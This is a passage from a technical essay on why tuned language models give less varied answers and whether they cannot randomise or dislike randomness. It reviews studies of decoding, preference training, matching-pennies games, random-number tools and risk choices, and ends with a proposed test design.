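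This seems to contradict Cao, Valiant and Liang, who found that the entropy of base models' own prose rises with length. The samplers may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues attributed the rise to odd tokens that make later tokens harder to predict, and a top-p of 0.9 removes most odd tokens. If the samplers are the cause, whether a base model becomes more or less predictable over a long text depends on the decoder, and a tester should not compare the two studies' figures.

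### Why decoding settings matter less for some models

A low branching factor leaves the decoder few alternatives to remove or promote, so temperature and top-p should have little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the models reason step by step before answering science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The table shows accuracy under the mildest and strictest of four settings, the relative drop between them, and the branching factor at the strictest setting.

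| Model | Accuracy, *T* = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy, plain sampling | Relative drop | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% | 1.35 |

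Yang and colleagues summarise this as a change of less than 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't fit the summary, since it lost 20%, slightly more than the much larger base model. The branching factor predicts the drop better than whether a model is tuned, since the two models with a factor of 1.31 lost almost the same share of their accuracy. However, five models are too few to establish a rule, and DeepSeek's model has the lowest factor but not the smallest drop.

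Accuracy can stay the same while the wording varies, as with the benchmark scores from Song and colleagues, so stable exam scores are not evidence that a model's stories or opinions are all alike.

### Editing an answer and letting it continue

janus tested sameness across whole answers by editing replies from text-davinci-002 and letting the model continue, always at temperature zero. The unedited reply to a variant of the question about bugs ended by saying that each individual must decide whether to believe bugs are real. janus first replaced one word in the middle. The next few words adapted to the change, and the reply then returned to almost the same closing sentence. In a larger edit, some people believed in bugs because they mistook shadows for substance. This time the original last sentence came back word for word. janus tried several more edits before a reply escaped and concluded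 that bugs are probably real, and even then the model gave its tokens high probabilities.

janus calls such endings attractors, meaning states that the text reaches from many starting points. Greedy decoding exaggerates how strongly they attract, because it can return every time to an ending that has a probability of only 40%.

To repeat the test under plain sampling, a tester needs either public weights for a base model and its tuned version, or a service that lets users supply the start of an answer. The tester writes perhaps ten edits before seeing any results, cuts each reply just after the edit, and draws the same number of continuations from both models at temperature one with no truncation. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each continuation then counts how many reach the original ending. With 50 continuations per model, the difference between the two shares has a standard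 error of up to 10 percentage points, so only gaps of about 20 points or more are clear. With 200 per model, both figures are halved.

The base model should receive the same edited text, including the tuned model's opening words, because those words may account for much of the sameness. Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with certain phrases, such as "Sure", after which the base model's distributions are narrow too. When they let the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers and had a small tuned model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure, the branching factor fell quickly. This fits their hypothesis, though replacing the words at the most uncertain positions might itself remove some of the uncertainty. janus found no such attractors in the base model but doesn't say whether the base model started from the tuned model's opening words.

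The tester also needs an unedited control, cut at the same place. If a model writes the first part of an answer and then draws a fresh continuation with the same settings, the complete answers have the same probabilities as before, so their average accuracy or share of happy endings shouldn't change. A change suggests a problem with the experiment. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply when they resampled answers from the 25th or 200th token, and they read this as a sign that the model had committed to a path. By the argument above, the drop must have had another cause, such as a biased choice of answers to cut or a difference in settings or scoring.

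### How preference training could remove variety

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the penalty that keeps a tuned model close to its reference model. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers answer *y* to its only rival. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts this into a difference in reward of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Putting that into the standard formula for reward-based tuning gives

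$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the reference model likes both equally, then at β = 0.1 the odds rise from 4:1 to about a million to one. The minority's answer practically disappears, although a fifth of the raters wanted it.

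They argue that the same process eliminates harmless choices, such as between two synonyms. Under the formula, this happens only when β is very small or the raters clearly prefer one option. If the raters are evenly split, the reference model's odds don't change. A 51-to-49 preference becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

Removing the penalty would make things worse, because the best solution would then put all its probability on the highest reward. The trouble is that one weight does two jobs: it keeps the model near the reference and keeps its distribution spread out. Slocum and colleagues separate them by giving the entropy its own weight, λ, which leads to

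$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, p^{1/\lambda}$$

Setting λ = β gives the standard result. Larger values of λ act as a temperature of λ/β on whole answers, and at λ = 1 the raters' preferences enter in their original proportions.

They trained versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct with this method and compared them with a version trained by standard DPO. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more but began to include non-words and fragments of computer code. The new method at a whole-text temperature of 2 added variety with far less damage. Slocum and colleagues plotted three measures of variety against three of quality. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's token temperature, and in six it also beat top-p, top-k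 and min-p. (Min-p discards tokens below a cutoff that depends on how confident the model is.)

Variety also helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where the new method, with 128 attempts at each, solved 10% more than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised token temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The DPO model was also worse calibrated than the model it started from, but training with a higher whole-text temperature made calibration better than the starting model's.

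The comparison shows that the training objective affects variety when the preference data are the same. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made any released product's answers so similar, because a higher temperature on whole answers would add variety whatever had removed it. Sharpening can also be useful when disagreement between raters is noise, since following the majority is then sensible. Raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time in the preference data used for the story experiment.

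### Raters who prefer familiar text

A second explanation puts the blame on the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer text that sounds typical, even when it is no better. They write the reward as the answer's true quality plus a weight *w* times its log-probability under the base model. The best solution is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + w/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

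Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so tuning sharpens the base model's distribution. This is the special case where reward and temperature have the same effect, here applied to whole answers. In the story example, with an exponent of 2, the tuned model would mostly write the B story, which is the most likely single text, even though most of the base model's stories open with A.

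To look for this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 when one base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another, and both were highly statistically significant.

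The bias seems real, but its effect on long answers is hard to judge. The estimate uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for an answer of *n* tokens is 1 + *w*/(*n*β). With *w* = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. Ratings and rewards may also be on different scales, so both figures are rough guides at best.

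Both explanations concern preference training, but much of the loss of variety occurs earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zhang and colleagues followed the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models on a poetry task, scoring variety as 100% minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after SFT 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%, so SFT accounts for about seven tenths of the drop. Branching factor results for story writing are mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the branching factor fell more during SFT (42%) than during DPO (21%), but in the 13-billion-parameter model it fell less during SFT (15%) than during DPO (26%). In a third set of models, Yang and colleagues found that it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT and only to 2.17 with DPO.

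SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs that are more alike than those in a target collection, and finds that some models vary more than the target. Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target by either raising or lowering its variety. So a base model isn't necessarily the right standard for how much variety a task should have, even when it is the right baseline for measuring what tuning changed.

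### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user prompts the model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. On the Tulu 3 model after DPO, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while the ordinary prompt kept less than a quarter.

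The verbalized sampling study used a default temperature of 0.7 with no top-p truncation, so its baseline replies came from a sharpened distribution. It therefore repeated the poetry task with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and again with top-p values from 0.7 to 1. It also varied the min-p cutoff on two open models. In every sweep, verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than the ordinary prompt, so a low temperature can't explain the whole advantage. The Tulu comparison had no such sweep, and the gap between its checkpoints could shrink or grow under plain sampling.

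Much of the benefit may come from the list and not from the stated probabilities. Human judges rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more of a difference.

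A fully deterministic model can also get a high variety score from lists. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, five from each of six requests. If all six replies contained the same five jokes, 360 of the 435 pairs would still be two different jokes, and the model would look varied. To test whether the model is random, a tester has to compare the lists with one another, for example by checking how often the first joke is the same. Jang and colleagues compared lists of coin flips and other draws this way and found that the order hardly changed. Verbalized sampling shows that a tuned model can still write varied answers, which is a different ability from drawing one of them at random.

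### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They report detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 replies per request at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

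Jiang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which removes every alternative wherever one token has at least 90% of the probability, although they call their settings maximally aggressive. They also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, which is far more random but still excludes unlikely tokens. With that setup, 61% of reply pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore remained after a big change in the decoder, which is good evidence that it comes from the weights.

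The similarity scores lack a proper baseline. Replies paired at random from different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than a description resembles a poem. Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale. Fifty people's answers to each request would show how much similarity the request itself produces, and base models' answers would show how much tuning adds. Without these comparisons, the study shows that the models give similar answers, but not whether the cause is tuning, shared training text or training on one another's output.

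Researchers disagree about how much decoding contributes to the lack of variety. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* attributes conventional results to common decoding methods, which suit questions with correct answers, and proposes a new method. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* finds that changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code, and suggests tuning as a likely cause. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* describes collapse as a narrowing of the model's internal states and argues that adjusting token probabilities can't reliably prevent it. A new decoder that increases variety doesn't prove that the old one caused the problem, because the new one may be compensating for a learned preference for a few answers. Proving that would require showing that plain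 sampling from the same model already gives varied answers.

In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, a small experiment from early 2026, Smith asked five newer Claude models for random first names, about 37,500 times in all. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" to the simplest prompt in all 100 replies at the default temperature, which is still consistent with other names having a combined probability of up to about 3%. Across all prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were more varied, with around 6.3 bits of entropy each, compared with 4.5 bits for Sonnet 4.5. Those totals pool male and female names and include prompts with random words added, so they overstate the variety of replies to any single prompt. When Smith asked Sonnet 4.5 for a name from any culture in history and told it to imagine a uniform distribution, its entropy fell from 3.9 bits to 3.1, and "Amara" made up 48% of its female names.

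## Telling a dislike of randomness from an inability to randomise

A model that answers "Marcus" in all of a hundred replies has narrow outputs, but this alone does not show that it dislikes randomness. A dislike, in the sense used here, is a learned disposition to choose a fixed outcome over an equally good random one when both are offered. The model should make this choice across wordings, option orders and sampling settings, since otherwise a word, a position or the decoder might explain it.

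A model with narrow outputs can still prefer randomness. A model that always takes a lottery ticket over a sure prize is perfectly predictable, even though it picks the random option every time. The tuned Llama models' predictable play at rock-paper-scissors doesn't show whether they disliked randomness or were unable to randomise, because they couldn't leave the move to a die.

### A game that rewards unpredictability

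Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, separated choosing a good random strategy from carrying one out. To study the first, he used asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table gives Row's prize and then Column's when the base prize is $10.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k* × $10, $10 | $10, $20 |
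| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes in the proportions that give the other the same expected prize from either action. If Row plays Top with probability *t*, Column expects 10*t* + 20(1 − *t*) from Left and 20*t* + 10(1 − *t*) from Right. These are equal at *t* = 1/2, whatever *k* is. The same calculation for Row's prizes shows that Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*. Raising Row's top prize should therefore change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top.

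The second task has no opponent and no prizes. The prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The open models ran on local machines with top-p at 1 and top-k off, so at temperature one they used plain sampling. Luna and Gemini also ran at temperature one and Haiku at its default, but their providers don't disclose every sampler setting. Each decision began a new conversation, except in one treatment described below. Twelve versions of each prompt varied the letters, which action each letter stood for, and which came first. He collected 40 replies per version from the open models and 10 from the commercial ones.

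When they reasoned first, all six models let the size of their own prize affect their choices as Row, which would not happen in equilibrium. At *k* = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that an earlier experiment found in people. Top is attractive because it earns $45 on average against an opponent who picks at random, while Bottom earns $15.

None of the models reliably chose letters with the stated probabilities. Without reasoning, Gemma picked the more likely letter every time the probabilities were uneven. Nemotron favoured the letter named first in the prompt's instruction, and chose it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. With reasoning, Qwen, Gemma, Haiku and Gemini always picked the more likely letter when the probabilities were uneven, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

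A player who always picks the more likely letter, and picks each letter half the time when the target is 50%, would miss the nine targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. With reasoning, the six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

### Shares near one half can hide fixed choices

At *k* = 2 the game is symmetrical, and each model playing Row chose Top close to the correct 50% of the time overall. But with reasoning on, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Half the prompts listed Top first, so this habit produced a Top share near 50%.

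Something similar happened in the second task when the target was 50%. Gemini gave the named letter 51% of the time overall, which is the average of 35% when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when the prompt listed it second.

A tester can expose such habits by checking how often two replies to the same prompt agree. If a model picks one of two actions with probability *p*, the expected agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 50% for a fair coin. Foster found agreement rates between 94% and 100% for the six reasoning models when they played as Row at *k* = 2.

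Even within one prompt, a model can reach the target share by following a pattern rather than choosing at random. In a further treatment, models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier choices. With a 50% target, five of the six reached shares between 49% and 55%, but by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. The models could therefore vary their answers when they saw their earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid variety, but their choices were still predictable.

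### Raising the temperature

Foster planned temperatures from 0.25 to 2 for the open models with reasoning off, and dropped a setting if fewer than 95% of the first replies were valid. Nemotron failed this check at 1.25, Qwen at 1.5 and Gemma at 2. The table compares each model's lowest temperature with the highest one that passed. The third column shows how often the model chose the less common action on each game prompt, averaged over prompts. The last two columns cover the stated probabilities. For uneven targets, a perfect sampler would choose the less likely letter in 17.3% of replies.

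| Model | *T* | Less common action, game | Game prompts with at least 95% on one action (of 216) | Average error, stated probabilities (points) | Less likely letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 | 17.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 | 9.5 | 19.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 | 18.0 | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 | 36.7 | 36.6% |
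| Nemotron 3.5 | 1 | 36.1% | 0 | 29.8 | 37.8% |

Raising the temperature made the choices more varied, but the added variety did not follow the instructions. At temperature one, Qwen chose the named letter in about 18% of replies when the target was 1%, but in only 12% when the target was 10%. In the game, higher temperature pushed choices towards one half even when the equilibrium was not one half. At *k* = 8, Gemma's share of Left as Column rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the correct 12.5%.

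A low sampling temperature therefore can't explain the failures. This evidence also doesn't show that tuning caused them, because Foster tested no base models.

### What a random-number tool changed

Foster then offered the reasoning models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. He told them in the prompt that it was available "if you find it useful" and left the final choice to them. The tool came with no guidance on how to turn a number into a letter.

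| Model | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool | Error of a perfect sampler | Tool used, *k* = 2 | Tool used, *k* = 4 | Tool used, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 100% | 87% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 98% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 96% | 68% | 56% |
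| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The error columns cover the stated probabilities, and the last three columns cover the game. On the stated probabilities, four models used the tool in every decision and the other two used it in more than 99%. Their remaining errors were about as large as chance alone would produce. They nearly always chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability, or applied the equivalent rule from the top of the range.

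In the game, the tool helped only when models used it. After studying half of a model's replies, an opponent could still earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the estimated gains were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Why this favours inability

If a dislike of random outcomes had caused the failures on the stated probabilities, the tool should have made little difference, since a model could have ignored the number and picked the likelier letter as before. What the models lacked, it seems, was a source of randomness. Foster's keyword search of the reasoning without the tool points the same way. In 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen's, the text contained a statement that the model cannot randomise. Gemma's reasoning more often reported the result of an imagined draw, yet its final choice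 on uneven targets was always the likelier letter. (Foster chose the keywords after reading replies, and such statements may simply repeat what people write about language models.)

However, telling a model to follow a stated probability also tells it to randomise, so a model with a mild dislike of randomness might use the tool just to comply. The game at *k* = 2 is more informative because nothing there told the models to randomise, and both actions earn the same against an opponent who picks at random. The models could have named a letter at once, as they did without the tool, but they used the tool to draw a number in 96% to 100% of decisions, which is the opposite of what an aversion predicts. This still isn't a clean measurement of preference, because game theory recommends mixing here, and just mentioning a tool may prompt models to call it.

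Tool use fell at higher *k*, most sharply for Gemma, but the reasons that models gave without the tool suggest that this was not reluctance to randomise. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma as Row worked out that Top pays more if Column plays Left often enough, and chose Top. As Column, it predicted in half the sampled replies that Row would go for the large prize, which makes Right the better answer. In the other half, it concluded that the two actions would earn the same and broke the tie by joint earnings. In one reply as Row, it noted that the equilibrium calls for a coin flip and continued, "But since I have to pick one". Choosing the action that appears to pay more involves no dislike of chance, though the tie-breaking replies show that a fixed rule can replace a coin flip.

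A method that moves only part of the randomness outside the model has a similar effect. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) first asked four models to return 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, with 100 calls for each of 101 probabilities. They kept each API's default decoding settings. They then tried verbalized rejection sampling, in which the prompt supplies a candidate, 0 or 1, drawn with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept it.

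Suppose the target is 70% ones. The correct procedure accepts every 1 and accepts a 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If 100 candidates are split evenly between ones and zeros, this keeps 50 ones and about 21 zeros, which is about 70% ones. Averaged over four wordings, the distance between Llama-3.1-70B's answers and the target fell from about 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06. A perfect sampler with 100 draws per target would average about 0.03. The distance also fell for the other models.

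The model still has to randomise when it accepts or rejects, so the improvement isn't obvious in advance. Xiao and colleagues prove that the procedure reduces bias under mild assumptions, and they credit part of the gain to the prompt. Wording also affected direct requests. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes, instead of only that of a 1, cut Llama's error by as much as half, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. A fixed aversion to randomness should not depend so much on which outcome the prompt mentions. However, this study, like most of the others, never offered the models a non-random alternative.

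### A reward for one answer at a time

A comment under janus's 2022 post proposes a reason why training would leave a model able to describe a distribution but unable to draw from it. In RLHF, the reward depends on the prompt and a single answer, not on what the model would have answered on other occasions. People do care about those other answers, since many copies of a model answer the same requests.

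Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Gwern quotes in the same thread, describes a labeller whose prompt asks for a random number between 1 and 10. The labeller has to write or approve one number, but no single number is a good example of randomness. Karpathy adds that every prompt without a unique answer has the same problem, though it is less obvious.

The mathematics is short. If a model gives answer *y* with probability π(*y*) and that answer earns reward *r*(*y*), the average reward is

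$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

Rewarding each answer on its own cannot make an even spread the single best strategy. If all ten numbers earn the same reward, always answering 7 scores as well as an even spread, and if 7 earns slightly more than the others, always answering 7 scores best.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves some variety, but training can still magnify slight preferences. If the reference model chooses evenly among the ten numbers and 7 earns 0.2 more reward than the others, the probability of 7 rises from 10% to 86% at a penalty weight of β = 0.05. The reward neither punishes nor favours randomness, so small accidental differences in the ratings decide the outcome.

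The commenter thought enough training would eventually produce sensible randomised behaviour, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels. Gwern suggested attaching an identity number to each rater's answers during training. The model would then learn that raters differ, and a user could ask it what a new, fictional rater would say. A more direct remedy is to train on the whole distribution, as Baldelli and colleagues did with soft targets.

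This account fits reward training better than supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the data. If a hundred labellers wrote a hundred different numbers, a fine-tuned model should learn to spread its answers across them. Yet Jang and colleagues found that randomness began to decline during supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that developers often select the examples one at a time, which doesn't reward variety. The same is true of selecting top-rated outputs, as OpenAI did for part of text-davinci-002's training data. Reward training also doesn't always narrow a model's outputs much, as the Olmo 3 results showed.

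### The agent-like reading

janus offered a different interpretation. A base model acts as a simulator, continuing a text in any of the ways its many possible writers might. text-davinci-002, on the prompts that made it collapse, reminded janus more of a coherent agent pursuing a goal. janus added that the significance of this was still unclear.

Gwern developed the idea in the comments. A base model has to infer who is writing, and its uncertainty about this makes its continuations vary. If every tuning example comes from one kind of writer, a cautious and obedient clerk, the model no longer has to guess, and this source of variety disappears. Uncertainty about events that don't depend on the writer, such as a coin flip, should remain. This would explain why text-davinci-002 still produced fairly evenly distributed numbers in a simulated Python session. Python's random-number function works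 the same way whoever is writing.

The fair-die prompt counts against this explanation, because a die is also external to the writer, yet text-davinci-002 strongly favoured the highest number. Another commenter pointed out that no obvious goal makes 97 the best random number, and that strengthening the base model's most likely answers better explains the preference for 97.

Neither janus nor Gwern claims that a tuned model values predictability for its own sake. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest is predictable as a by-product, and it should use a random-number tool when mixing is the best strategy. Haiku's use of the tool in nearly every game decision is consistent with this. So even if the agent-like reading is correct, it doesn't establish an aversion to randomness.

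### Gambles and sure amounts

Studies of risk come closer to the criterion because they offer a fixed option and a random one. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in an imaginary game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They put each choice to the model 50 times at temperature 1, and tried both option orders and dozens of rewordings. Current models ran at their default reasoning settings. They measured the sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble, whose average payoff is 10.

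The full-size GPT models' switch point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfect risk neutrality. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that takes the gamble over 9 and refuses it at 10 has a switch point of about 9.5. If it instead chose each option half the time when the sure amount equalled the gamble's average of 10, its switch point would be near 10. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to take the sure 10 nearly every time.

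A dislike of randomness predicts that pattern, but any such dislike is weak, since one extra token on average is enough to make the model gamble. The model may only be following a common tie-breaking rule, which is to take the sure thing when the averages are equal. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. It switched at 9.10 when playing for itself and 7.98 when playing for a person, so it gave up about two tokens out of ten on the person's behalf. Its switch point also moved by almost a token when the order of the options changed, whereas those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not move.

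Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, included exact ties between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, and counterbalanced which option came first. Eight of the nine tuned models chose the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of these ties, while the ninth, GPT-4o mini, chose it in 56.6%. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5, but the service did not confirm it, and some models accept only their own default. If 0.5 did apply and each model had the same choice probabilities in every tie, 10.8% would correspond to about 26% at temperature one, and 38.1% to about 44%. The lower temperature could therefore explain part of the apparent caution, but not why these eight models favoured the sure amount.

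Some models avoid risk and others seek it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found GPT and Gemini models more risk-averse than people, but Claude and DeepSeek models strongly risk-seeking. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two ChatGPT models were more cautious in lottery choices than the survey respondents they were imitating. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their relative position on risk across very different tasks, which suggests that these attitudes are stable dispositions. Because the attitudes differ in direction between tuned models, they are not a general effect of tuning.

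Risk aversion is also not quite the same as a dislike of randomness. Someone who doesn't mind chance may still refuse a gamble because a second ten dollars is worth less to them than the first. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Gambles with stated odds also don't test for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown.

### Asking a model about its own randomness

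Models report poorly even on their own temperature, so asking a model whether it avoids randomness is a simple but unreliable test. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature at the default setting and at a low one. In most replies at the default setting, Gemini wrongly denied having a sampling temperature, and in some it confused the term with body temperature.

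*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) varied the temperature, had four models write a sentence, and asked them whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their answers depended much more on the style of the sentence than on the actual temperature.

Temperature acts only after the network has computed its logits, so a model's only evidence of its temperature is the text it has already written. Its learned preferences, unlike the temperature, are present in the weights, but a statement such as "I prefer certainty" is still sampled text that needs to be checked against the model's choices.

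### A test with equal prizes

None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version on a choice between a fixed and a random outcome of equal value, though a tester could do so.

1. Offer two prizes of equal value, such as a red pen and a blue pen. One option gives the red pen. The other lets a computer program pick either pen with equal probability. The amount at stake never varies, so caution about money can't affect the choice. In half the prompts, the fixed option gives the blue pen instead.
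2. Leave the random draw to the program. The model only has to name an option, so an inability to randomise can't affect the result.
3. Write about 30 wordings in advance, some with words such as "random" or "lottery" and some without. Use both option orders and several pairs of letters. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) crosses two orders with three instructions about explaining the answer in this way, for 324 questions per model.
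4. Give the base model and its tuned version the same completion prompt under plain sampling, then repeat the test with the tuned model's chat template. Where the weights are public, read the probabilities of the two answers directly. For a model that reasons first, sample the whole reply many times.
5. Add a small bonus to the random option, and in other prompts to the fixed one.

Averaging over the two orders can remove a preference for the first-listed option. Let *L*<sub>1</sub> be the logarithm of the odds of choosing the random option when it comes first, and *L*<sub>2</sub> the same quantity when it comes second. If position adds a constant *b* to the first option's logit relative to the second's, then

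$$\delta = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

Here δ is the preference for the random option, and a negative value means avoidance. Suppose a model chooses the random option 90% of the time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. Then *b* is 1.79, a strong bias toward whichever option comes first, and δ is 0.41, a mild preference for the random option. Temperature divides both numbers by *T* but can't change their signs, so as long as the model answers without reasoning, the sign of δ reflects the weights and not the sampler.

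The number of different wordings matters more than the number of replies. If a model had no overall preference and its small leanings varied independently between wordings, δ would be negative in at least 22 of 30 wordings less than 1% of the time. Near-copies of one sentence would not count as separate wordings.

A small bonus for choosing the random option distinguishes an aversion to randomness from a tie-breaking rule, whose effect should disappear once the random option is worth slightly more. The results can then be compared with how well the same model matches stated probabilities without a tool.

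| Follows stated probabilities? | Choice with equal prizes | Choice when the random option pays slightly more | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either option | Random | Inability without aversion |
| No | Fixed | Random | Inability and a tie-breaking rule |
| No | Fixed | Fixed | Inability and aversion |
| Yes | Fixed | Fixed | Aversion without inability |

The tester can attribute an aversion to tuning only if δ is also clearly lower in the tuned model than in its base model on the same prompts. If both models avoid the random option equally, the aversion probably comes from the text they both learned from, in which people often prefer a sure thing.
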